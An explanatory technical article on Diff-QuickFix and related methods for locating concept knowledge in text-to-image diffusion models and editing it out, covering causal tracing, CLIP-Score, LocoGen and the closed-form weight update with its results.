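# Diff-QuickFix: locating and editing concept knowledge in text-to-image diffusion models

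## How a prompt becomes an image, and why people erase concepts

Diff-QuickFix is a method for removing or changing a concept in the image generator Stable Diffusion, such as a painter's style, a film character or an outdated fact. In under a second, it recalculates one weight matrix in the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers. Basu, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Adobe Research introduced it in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

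The main Diff-QuickFix experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, the usual test model for this kind of research in 2023. The researchers chose it so that their results could be compared with two earlier papers on removing concepts, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) and *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Its code and weights are public, so anyone can inspect and change it. The model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers); a UNet, which removes noise step by step until an image appears; and a decoder, which produces the pixels.

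### The text encoder

Given the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a tokeniser lowercases the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 49,152. It adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to 77 positions. The encoder then looks up a vector for each token.

The encoder comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions in the same batch. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4, the developers took the text encoder from a CLIP model called ViT-L/14 and kept it fixed while they trained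 the rest, so it had no training in making images. Basu and colleagues call the encoder ViT-L/336px, but the developers' name for it is probably safer to use.

It consists of 12 blocks. Each block holds a self-attention layer followed by an MLP, a small network that works on every position separately. Only the self-attention layers move information between positions, and since Diff-QuickFix changes one of them, it is worth going through what such a layer computes. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The layer multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

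$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Then it adds up the values with those weights and multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, the output matrix:

$$\text{output}_i = W_{out} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

The block adds this output to $x_i$ and passes the result on. (In practice a layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, and $W_{out}$ mixes their joined results. The formulas also omit normalisation and constant terms.) Diff-QuickFix replaces only $W_{out}$ in the first block. Because that matrix comes last in the layer and only multiplies its input, a formula can give its new value without training.

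Because of the condition $j \le i$, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector for "house" is the same whether the prompt goes on to name Van Gogh or Monet. The final token of the name, called the "last subject token", is the first position that can draw on the whole name. Later positions can too, including padding positions, which contain no word. CLIP's encoder does not mask its padding, and *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) concludes that the padding vectors therefore also carry meaning from the prompt. The layer applies the same $W_{out}$ at all 77 positions of every prompt, whether or not the prompt mentions Van Gogh, so an edit to $W_{out}$ could in principle disturb the image for any prompt.

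Newer image models use different text encoders. SD-XL combines two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model (*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, 2024).

### From noise to pixels

Stable Diffusion generates an image in a compressed "latent" space and converts it to pixels only at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, so it has 1/48 as many numbers as the picture.

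Generation begins with a latent of random noise. At each step, the UNet takes the current latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors $c$, and estimates the noise in the latent, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$. A sampling rule uses this estimate to compute a slightly less noisy latent, and the process repeats. CompVis used 50 steps when evaluating the model.

The prompt enters the UNet through its cross-attention layers. These use the same arithmetic as self-attention, except that the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text vectors. A patch of the latent that is turning into sky can therefore draw on the vectors that carry "Van Gogh". The UNet also has self-attention layers, in which patches draw on one another. These can matter for a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars and found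 that self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the prompt included the word "car".

Left at that, the model would follow prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At every step the UNet makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

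$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big).$$

With $s = 1$, this is the estimate for the prompt. The example code from CompVis sets $s$ to 7.5. (Basu and colleagues write the rule with the prompted estimate as the starting point, so their scale $\alpha$ equals $s - 1$.) To make the empty-text estimate usable, the developers dropped the caption from 10% of the examples in the last stage of training. A high $s$ makes images match the prompt more closely but also resemble each other more. Guidance also amplifies the effect of an edit to the text encoder. If the vectors for "Van Gogh" move towards those for "painting", the difference in the formula changes at every step, and the sampler multiplies that change by $s$.

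After the last step the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

### Why developers want concepts gone

The training images came from LAION, a collection scraped from the web, and included many that people object to. Artists' styles are the best-known case. A prompt with "art in the style of" and an artist's name can produce a passable imitation, and by early 2023 several artists had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Kumari and colleagues hold that every creator should be able to opt out of such a model at any time. They also worry about memorised images, where the model returns a near copy of a training picture. Characters such as R2D2 and Snoopy raise trademark questions. The model can also produce sexual images when the user hasn't asked for them.

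Basu and colleagues add outdated facts to the list. The unedited model drew Queen Elizabeth for "the British monarch" after Charles had succeeded her. An edit that corrects an outdated fact has to replace it with something specific.

Removing the offending images from the training data and training again takes a lot of computing and only partly works. CompVis put the computing time for Stable Diffusion version 1 at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 24 days on the 256 processors the developers used. (Gandikota and colleagues give the same figure for the later Stable Diffusion 2.0.) Repeating that for every artist's request is impractical. Stability trained 2.0 on data without the explicit images that a filter had caught, but when Gandikota and colleagues ran 2.0 and v1.4 on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 images from 2.0, compared with 796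 from v1.4. Users also complained that image quality had suffered.

Filtering finished images takes far fewer resources. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter, but anyone with the code can turn it off.

The remaining option is to change the trained model's weights, which is called "concept erasure". Kumari and colleagues have the user name a broader concept for the model to produce instead, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" or "painting" for "Van Gogh", and Diff-QuickFix does the same. A good edit removes the target concept and leaves everything else unchanged, including related concepts such as other cats. Crude edits fail at this second requirement, called retention. When Kumari and colleagues simply trained the model to do badly on the target concept, closely related concepts got worse too.

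"Erasure" may be too strong a word, though. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. Diff-QuickFix doesn't change the UNet, so the UNet can still produce any Van Gogh-style image it could before the edit, given suitable text vectors. Basu and colleagues concede that a carefully optimised prompt might recover the concept.

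### Causal tracing in language models

Before editing a single matrix in a model, one has to choose which. Basu and colleagues borrowed their search method from research on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, a procedure that runs the model three times on the same prompt, to investigate where GPT models store facts.

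Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run the researchers record all the internal activations, meaning the vectors at every position and layer. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", right at the start, and the model will probably get the city wrong. The third run starts from the same noise, but at one position and one layer the researchers put the clean activation back and let the computation carry on from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that one activation carried much of what the noise had destroyed. The measure is the indirect effect,

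$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}),$$

and repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where restoration helps.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Strong effects right before the answer were expected, but this earlier site, in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, was new. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution there had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

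To check the role of the MLPs, they restored activations as before but held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the benefit must have been passing through the MLPs above. Doing the same to attention produced no such drop. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence. They then rewrote individual facts by changing one MLP matrix. Diff-QuickFix also uses tracing to find where to edit.

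The result seems to carry over to newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the traces on Gemma-2-2B and finds the widest gap between MLPs and attention in layers 3 to 10.

Tracing shows that restoring an activation is enough to bring an answer back. But that activation also contains what earlier layers put into it, so the weights of the layer where it appears may not store the fact or be the best ones to edit. In Stable Diffusion, tracing gave a different result, pointing to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder.

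### CLIP-Score

A language model assigns "Seattle" a probability, which a researcher can read off. An image model returns a picture, and something has to judge whether the picture looks like a Van Gogh. For thousands of images that something is usually CLIP-Score, from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*. CLIP turns the image into a vector $v$ and the text into a vector $c$, and the score measures how nearly the two point in the same direction:

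$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0).$$

Raw cosines run from about 0 to 0.4 in practice, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches that range to about 0 to 1. Basu and colleagues report scores between 0.2 and 0.3, which look like raw cosines, so a drop of 0.05 is a larger change than it would be on the stretched scale. When tracing, they take a high score against the original caption to mean that a restoration brought the concept back. After an edit, they count a low score against the erased concept as success.

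Hessel and colleagues designed the measure for judging captions. On a set of expert ratings, its scores matched human judgments slightly better than those of any earlier metric, and it didn't need a human-written caption for comparison. It is worse at judging how the parts of a picture fit together. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) reports that it tends to miss wrong spatial relations, attributes attached to the wrong object, word order and negation. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces part of this weakness to how CLIP matches images with text, which makes a yellow sphere beside a red cube hard to tell from a red sphere beside a yellow cube. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) argues that local detail can also be lost because CLIP compresses each image into one vector. These faults should matter less for a painter's style, which usually covers the whole canvas,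 than for a small object in a corner.

A low score after an edit is harder to interpret than a high score after a restoration, because even a grey rectangle would score badly against "Van Gogh". Kumari and colleagues therefore also score the edited model on neighbouring concepts, where the score should stay high. Diff-QuickFix's scores need extra care because the scoring model and the edited encoder both come from CLIP. If CLIP draws a distinction poorly, the edit may lose it without the score showing the loss.

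## Tracing concepts through the UNet and the text encoder

To find where Stable Diffusion handles a concept, Basu and colleagues adapted the clean, corrupted and restored runs that Meng and colleagues used on GPT models. For the caption "apple in Van Gogh style", they add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh" so that the image no longer follows the caption. They then copy in one layer's activations from the clean run, which used the unaltered embeddings. If Van Gogh's style returns, they call those activations a "causal state".

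The researchers traced the UNet and the text encoder separately. The UNet has 70 layers: 16 self-attention, 16 cross-attention and 16 feedforward layers (small networks like the text encoder's MLPs), plus 22 ResNet layers, which combine neighbouring cells of the latent. The latent passes through down-blocks, where the grid of cells shrinks, then a mid-block, then up-blocks, where it grows again. The UNet runs at every denoising step, so the researchers restored the chosen layer at every step. In the text encoder, which runs once per image, they restored one of the 24 self-attention and MLP layers at one token, then passed the resulting vectors to the UNet.

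The indirect effect is the restored image's CLIP-Score against the original caption minus the corrupted image's. The corrupted image is the same whichever layer is restored, so its score doesn't affect the ranking of layers. The researchers therefore dropped it and used only the restored image's score.

For captions, they combined lists of words:

| Attribute | Example | Combinations | Captions |
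|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | "a photo of a vase in a room" | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | "a blue car" | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
| Action | "a giraffe eating" | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

The printed list of 24 objects includes "tv" twice, so there may be slightly fewer distinct captions. They also wrote captions for viewpoint and for the number of objects, but set these aside because the unedited model often gets them wrong.

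In the conference version of the paper, Basu and colleagues note that CLIP-Scores differ little between pictures that are faithful to their captions and pictures that aren't, so they used human judgments to set the threshold for causal layers. For 10 prompts per attribute, people marked whether each restored picture was faithful. The researchers kept the layers that passed on all 10 prompts, averaged the CLIP-Score for each of those layers, and used the lowest average as that attribute's threshold for the full set of captions. Because the differences in score are so small, a slightly different threshold could reclassify a fair number of layers, so I would not rely on any exact count of causal layers.

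### Which UNet layers bring a concept back

Many UNet layers could restore a concept, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colour or action. A ResNet layer in the second down-block (down-1-resnet-1) restored objects, a feedforward layer in the same block restored colours, and the cross-attention layer in the mid-block restored actions. Causal states were densest in the up-blocks, although these four examples all come earlier. Apart from the mid-block layer for action, cross-attention seemed to matter little. This surprised Basu and colleagues, since the prompt enters the UNet only through cross-attention, and they concluded that much of the model's knowledge is stored in self-attention and ResNet layers.

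In a further test, the researchers replaced the vectors for the whole caption, not just the subject, with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored layer. When they restored down-1-resnet-1, their example images still showed the right object. They infer that an active causal state can bypass the prompt altogether.

This test also suggests a more modest reading of the UNet results. By the time the clean run reaches that ResNet layer, earlier cross-attention layers have already used the prompt, and after the first denoising step the latent contains the beginnings of the right object. Copying the layer's activations at every step therefore copies much of the clean picture. In the style result, the first self-attention layer comes before any cross-attention layer, so no word of the prompt has reached it within a single step. Any information it carries about Van Gogh must have come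 through the latent from earlier steps of the clean run, so the layer's own weights need not store anything about him.

The researchers call knowledge in the UNet "distributed" in the sense that they found many layers that can each restore it alone. If the knowledge were split into pieces across the layers, no single layer could do so. This makes editing difficult, because an editor would have to change all of these layers, and most contain non-linear steps that rule out a closed-form edit.

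### A single state in the text encoder

The results for the text encoder were much simpler. For all four attributes, only restoring the first self-attention layer at the last subject token brought the concept back. Restoring the self-attention layers in blocks 4 and 5 at the same token failed, and so did restoring any MLP, whereas in GPT models the middle MLPs had mattered most.

The last subject token is the expected location, since earlier positions lack the full name. The self-attention layer in block 0 probably also benefits from being early. Its clean output feeds all eleven later blocks, whereas a clean output from block 5 is added to a running sum that the noise has already corrupted. Being early can't be the full explanation, though, because the MLP in block 0 comes almost as early and restoring it doesn't work.

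The result also held in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which uses a larger CLIP encoder with 46 layers. In the example images, restoring the first self-attention layer at the last subject token brought the concept back, but restoring layers 3 or 9 did not. Diff-QuickFix is based on this finding and on a direct test in which edits to the encoder's other self-attention layers failed.

### Newer models and LocoGen

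Not every model has the single causal state found in the text encoders of these two. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), by much the same group, reports tracing SD-XL and DeepFloyd and finding no single causal state in either text encoder. The UNets differed as well, with about 5% of SD-XL's layers being causal and DeepFloyd having no strong causal states.

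The researchers suggest that a single causal state arises only in models that use a CLIP text encoder alone. This is a broad rule to draw from a handful of models, but it is consistent with their designs. SD-XL's UNet receives vectors from two encoders, so restoring a state in one encoder may leave the other's corrupted vectors in place. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder lets each token use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, so information about Van Gogh needn't be concentrated in the last token of his name. In both models, tracing doesn't identify a single matrix to edit.

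The group therefore devised LocoGen, another search method, for the UNet's cross-attention layers. Normally all these layers receive the same text vectors. LocoGen gives a few adjacent layers the vectors of a different prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting", while the rest still receive those of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, those few layers control it. For styles and objects, the researchers look for the layers that give the lowest CLIP-Score against the original prompt. For facts, they look for the highest score against a corrected prompt, such as "Joe Biden" for "the President of the United States".

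With $M$ cross-attention layers and groups of $m$, there are only $M - m + 1$ adjacent groups to try. In SD-XL, with 70 layers and groups of five, that makes 66, compared with about 12 million if the layers could lie anywhere. To choose $m$, the researchers look for the smallest group that brings the score past a threshold. In Stable Diffusion v1.5 two layers were enough, and adding more barely lowered the score further. In the other models the groups had between two and five layers. The table gives the first layer of each group:

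| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | varies with the prompt | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) |

OpenJourney is a Stable Diffusion variant fine-tuned on images from the generator Midjourney. It stores concept knowledge in the same places as v1.5, which the researchers take as a sign that location depends more on a model's architecture than on its fine-tuning data. DeepFloyd is harder to characterize because the layers that store the knowledge change with the prompt, even within one attribute.

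To check the layers, the group showed five evaluators 132 pairs of images, 33 for each model except DeepFloyd. Each pair had an ordinary image and one made with the swapped prompt, and the evaluators rated from 1 to 5 how much the style, object or fact had changed. The group counted every rating above 1 as confirmation, including slight changes, and reported that 92.58% of cases were confirmed. For facts, 86.67% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with only 37.50% for styles. Only 13.89% of style ratings were 5, which meant that the style had been removed as completely as possible. So the layers clearly influence style, but swapping the prompt there often leaves some of the style in the image.

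### Why tracing and LocoGen disagree

Tracing suggested that cross-attention hardly matters, yet LocoGen can weaken a style through two cross-attention layers. Both results can be right because the two methods intervene in opposite directions. In tracing, researchers corrupt the words everywhere and look for one layer that is enough to restore the concept. Restoring a single cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion v1.4 leaves the other 15 working from corrupted vectors, so it could easily fail even if every layer matters. With LocoGen, researchers leave the words intact in most layers and look for a few whose change is enough to remove the concept.

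For erasing a concept, evidence about removal is closer to the purpose than evidence about restoration.

LocoGen's search is also limited, because the swapped prompt goes in through cross-attention and so the search can't pick out a self-attention or ResNet layer. Instead of swapping prompts, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 vague prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled the results with a separate classifier, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. Activations after self-attention generally predicted a person's gender better than those after cross-attention, with a peak towards the middle of the UNet. Successful prediction shows only that the information is present in a layer. But when they shifted the activations in a few of the best self-attention layers, their measure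 of gender imbalance fell from 0.564 to 0.087, so those layers do affect the outcome. It may be that cross-attention brings in what the prompt specifies and self-attention determines much of the rest.

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, examined individual weights instead of whole layers. They estimated each weight's contribution to a concept as $w_i\,\partial J/\partial w_i$, where $J$ measures how well the model produces the concept, and set the highest-scoring weights to zero. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, this cut the share of church images that a classifier recognised as churches from 76.2% to 1.6%, while accuracy on other classes fell from 78.4% to 73.5%. They conclude that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights, and contrast this with the finding that it is "distributed". The two are compatible, since those weights can still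 be scattered over many layers. They also found weights that suppress a concept, so that zeroing them makes it more likely to appear. Restoring one layer at a time does not reveal these weights.

### Locating concepts in diffusion transformers

Many newer image models replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that process the latent as a sequence of patches. Some, such as PixArt-α and SANA, still take in the prompt through cross-attention. Others, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, use joint attention, in which words and patches attend to each other and the representations of both change from layer to layer.

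Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* that LocoGen has trouble with joint attention. Each layer receives text vectors that earlier layers have already altered, so LocoGen can't simply give it new ones from the encoder. They instead ran the model on a second prompt, stored the keys and values that each layer computed from the text, and inserted these into the original run one layer at a time. They tested this on written words in images, such as a given word on a sign. One attention layer out of 24 controlled the word in Stable Diffusion 3, one out of 22 in DeepFloyd, and three out of 70 in SD-XL. DeepFloyd can therefore have a well-defined location for written words even though its layers for styles and facts vary with the prompt.

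Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, covered a wider range of concepts, including 1,108 artists' styles. For each block, they measured how much a text token $j$ contributes to an image patch $i$, adding up over the attention heads $h$ (the parallel comparisons within a layer):

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_{o} \Big\|_2.$$

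Here $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the token's value vector and $W_o$ is the output matrix. They averaged this quantity over patches and picked the blocks with the highest totals for the concept's tokens. They checked the choice by giving those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman".

Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, animals were more spread out than celebrities, places or copyrighted characters. Artists also differed from one another. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four blocks were enough for about 80% of the styles, but Picasso typically needed six to eight and Van Gogh around 12. Van Gogh's style, a standard test case for concept erasure, is therefore one of the harder ones to localize in that model. Zarei and colleagues also tried every run of six adjacent blocks, much as in LocoGen.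 The best run lowered the CLIP-Score from 0.2255 to 0.2023, slightly further than the blocks their own method chose (0.2061), but the search took about 28 times as long.

*FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also revived tracing in a modified form. It compared prompts that differed only in the gender or race of a person with a given occupation. Both runs started from the same noise. Early in generation, one layer's activations for the image patches were copied from one run to the other, and the result was scored by how closely it resembled the image from the run that supplied them. Copying had the strongest effect at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev, and at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. Layer 10, which controls written words in Stable Diffusion 3, is not among them, so location seems to depend on the concept, and perhaps on the method.

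Chen and colleagues also followed the text vectors of neutral prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and found that they soon drifted towards those of the stereotyped version. They attribute this to joint attention, which lets the partly generated image influence the text vectors. An edit to the text encoder would set only their starting values. *DifFRACT* (2026), which breaks a diffusion transformer's activations down into separate features, reports that most text features in the late layers respond to control tokens such as the end-of-sequence marker, and suggests that the content of the words has largely moved into the image patches. If so, swapping text vectors in those layers would reveal little about a concept, even if the layers still shape how it looks.

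## The closed-form edit and what it achieved

Diff-QuickFix recalculates the output matrix of the first self-attention layer so that the layer gives roughly the same output for "Van Gogh" as it used to give for "painting". The user supplies one or more such pairs of phrases, and the method needs no images.

### The objective and its solution

For each pair $i$, the edit uses two vectors from the encoder's first self-attention layer. The vector $k_i$ is taken from the erased phrase, at the last subject token, just before the output matrix. The vector $v_i$ is taken from the replacement phrase, at its last token, just after the original output matrix $W'$. Basu and colleagues call these the "key" and "value", but they are not the keys and values inside the attention layer. In the earlier formula for self-attention, $k_i$ is the whole weighted sum that $W_{out}$ multiplies.

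The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W'\|^2.$$

The first term is small when $W$ sends each erased concept to its replacement. The second adds up the squared changes to every entry of the matrix, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets their weight. Without the second term, infinitely many matrices would perfectly fit a single pair of concept and replacement, including some that ruin the images for every other prompt.

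*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) had already applied this objective to the key and value matrices of the UNet's cross-attention layers, to change assumptions such as roses being red. Its method, TIME, matches each word of a source prompt ("a pack of roses") with the same word in a more specific prompt ("a pack of blue roses"). Diff-QuickFix applies the formula to a different part of the model and uses only the last subject token.

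The derivation is the same in both cases. Differentiate the objective with respect to $W$, set the result to zero and divide by two:

$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)k_i^T + \lambda (W - W') = 0.$$

Then collect the terms that contain $W$ on one side:

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T.$$

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse. For any non-zero vector $x$, multiplying it by $x^T$ on the left and $x$ on the right gives $\lambda\|x\|^2 + \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^2$, which is positive. The solution is therefore

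$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

The objective is strictly convex, so this solution is its only minimum. The query and key matrices have no such simple solution because changes to them pass through the exponentials that set the attention weights.

### What the edit does to other words

With a single pair, the formula simplifies. Write $W = W' + \Delta$ and substitute it into the equation before last:

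$$\Delta(\lambda I + kk^T) = (v - W'k)k^T.$$

Since $k^T(\lambda I + kk^T) = (\lambda + \|k\|^2)k^T$, the change to the matrix must be

$$\Delta = \frac{(v - W'k)k^T}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}.$$

Any other vector $q$ that reaches the output matrix now comes out as

$$Wq = W'q + \frac{k \cdot q}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}(v - W'k).$$

So every vector shifts in the same direction, the one that leads from the erased concept's old output to its replacement, and the size of the shift is proportional to the overlap $k \cdot q$. (If the overlap is negative, the shift goes the opposite way.)

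A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let $W' = I$, so that the original matrix changes nothing, and let $k = (2, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then $v - W'k = (-2, 1)$ and $\lambda + \|k\|^2 = 5$, which gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Vector | Overlap with $k$ | Output before | Output after |
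|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept, (2, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Unrelated vector, (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Partly related vector, (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |

The erased concept moves 80% of the way to its replacement. The vector (0, 3) does not move because it is at a right angle to $k$, but (1, 1) shifts half as far as the concept even though it was not a target of the edit.

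The vector at the end of "Van Gogh" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" differs from the one for the name alone, because the layer also mixes in the preceding words. The edit carries over to the longer prompt only because the two vectors overlap. But the vector for another painter may also overlap with $k$.

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't avoid this. In the example, $\lambda = 4$ would halve the shift of (1, 1) compared with no penalty, but it would also leave the erased concept only halfway to its replacement. With one pair, $\lambda$ only scales the update, so the ratio of a neighbour's shift to the target's stays the same.

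Orgad and colleagues measured the trade-off in generated images. After an edit such as "a dog" to "a green dog", they checked how often related prompts ("a puppy") followed the edit and how often neighbouring ones ("a cat") stayed unchanged. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 on their small validation set, success on related prompts fell from 67.8% to 33.1%, while success on neighbouring prompts rose only from 65.4% to 74.5%. The calculation became numerically unstable when $\lambda$ was below 0.01.

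In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the penalty on changes to $W$, which protects all vectors equally. This penalty is equivalent to penalising changes in $W$'s output for every coordinate direction, whether or not any real word's vector lies in that direction. They replace it with a term $\|Wc_j - W'c_j\|^2$ for each concept $c_j$ on a list of concepts to protect, and the solution still has a closed form. Diff-QuickFix has no such list, so whether removing Van Gogh also damages Monet depends on how much their vectors overlap.

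Even a perfect fit would not make the encoder process "Van Gogh" exactly like "painting", because the block adds the layer's output to an incoming vector that still represents the last piece of the painter's name. The tracing result suggests that later layers depend more on the layer's output than on this vector, so the edit can probably still work.

### Results for styles, objects and facts

Basu and colleagues tested the edit on five styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects (cat, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). The CLIP-Score between the erased concept and the images generated after the edit fell on average for both styles and objects. In the example images, prompts for R2D2 produced generic robots. In the first trials on Stable Diffusion v2.1, the edit also removed Van Gogh, Monet and R2D2, judging from example images.

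They also edited five facts:

| Prompt | Before the edit | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| President of the United States | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| British monarch | Queen Elizabeth | Charles |
| President of Brazil | Jair Bolsonaro | Lula da Silva |
| Vice President of the United States | A mix of US politicians | Kamala Harris |
| England Test cricket captain | A random English cricketer | Ben Stokes |

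The score against the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score against the correct one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. These two numbers together are better evidence than a low score for an erased style, because a ruined image would not match the new president. (The first edit has since gone out of date itself, as Trump returned to office in 2025.)

An edit of this kind can only redirect a prompt to something the model can already draw. If the UNet had never learned what Ben Stokes looks like, no change to the text encoder's output matrix would make it draw his face. TIME has the same limitation. Orgad and colleagues reported that its success rate correlated at 0.73 with the unedited model's ability to draw the desired result from an explicit prompt.

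### Many edits at once

The formula sums over pairs, so one calculation can remove either one concept or ten. Basu and colleagues removed all ten styles and objects together and got scores similar to those from single edits. They report that the edited model could not produce any of the ten in the example images.

The pairs do interact, though. "Cat" and "Grumpy Cat" end in the same token, so their $k$ vectors are probably very similar. If "Grumpy Cat" maps to "cat", as in Kumari and colleagues' setup, while "cat" maps to something else, one matrix has to map two similar vectors to different targets. The formula finds a least-squares fit, which may leave both concepts slightly off target.

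In a larger test, Diff-QuickFix removed the styles of 50 artists at once. The artists came from a ranking of those whose styles Stable Diffusion can imitate, and included photographers such as Ansel Adams and the architect Zaha Hadid as well as painters. The average CLIP-Score between the generated images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. This drop is larger than the one for outdated facts, and it is substantial given the narrow range of raw CLIP-Scores.

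The effect on other artists' styles is less clear. Basu and colleagues edited one concept at a time and scored images of the other nine against their original captions. The scores were essentially unchanged, and example images showed Monet's style intact after Van Gogh's was removed. This is encouraging for single edits, but the test didn't cover models with 10 or 50 concepts removed, where an unrelated prompt has more vectors to overlap with.

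Most of the nine comparisons are also rather easy. Removing Van Gogh should not affect R2D2 or Snoopy. The harder cases compare one painter with another, and cat with Grumpy Cat. In the cat case, the right outcome isn't obvious. The test counts Grumpy Cat as a concept to preserve after "cat" is removed, but a model that can no longer draw cats ought to have trouble drawing Grumpy Cat.

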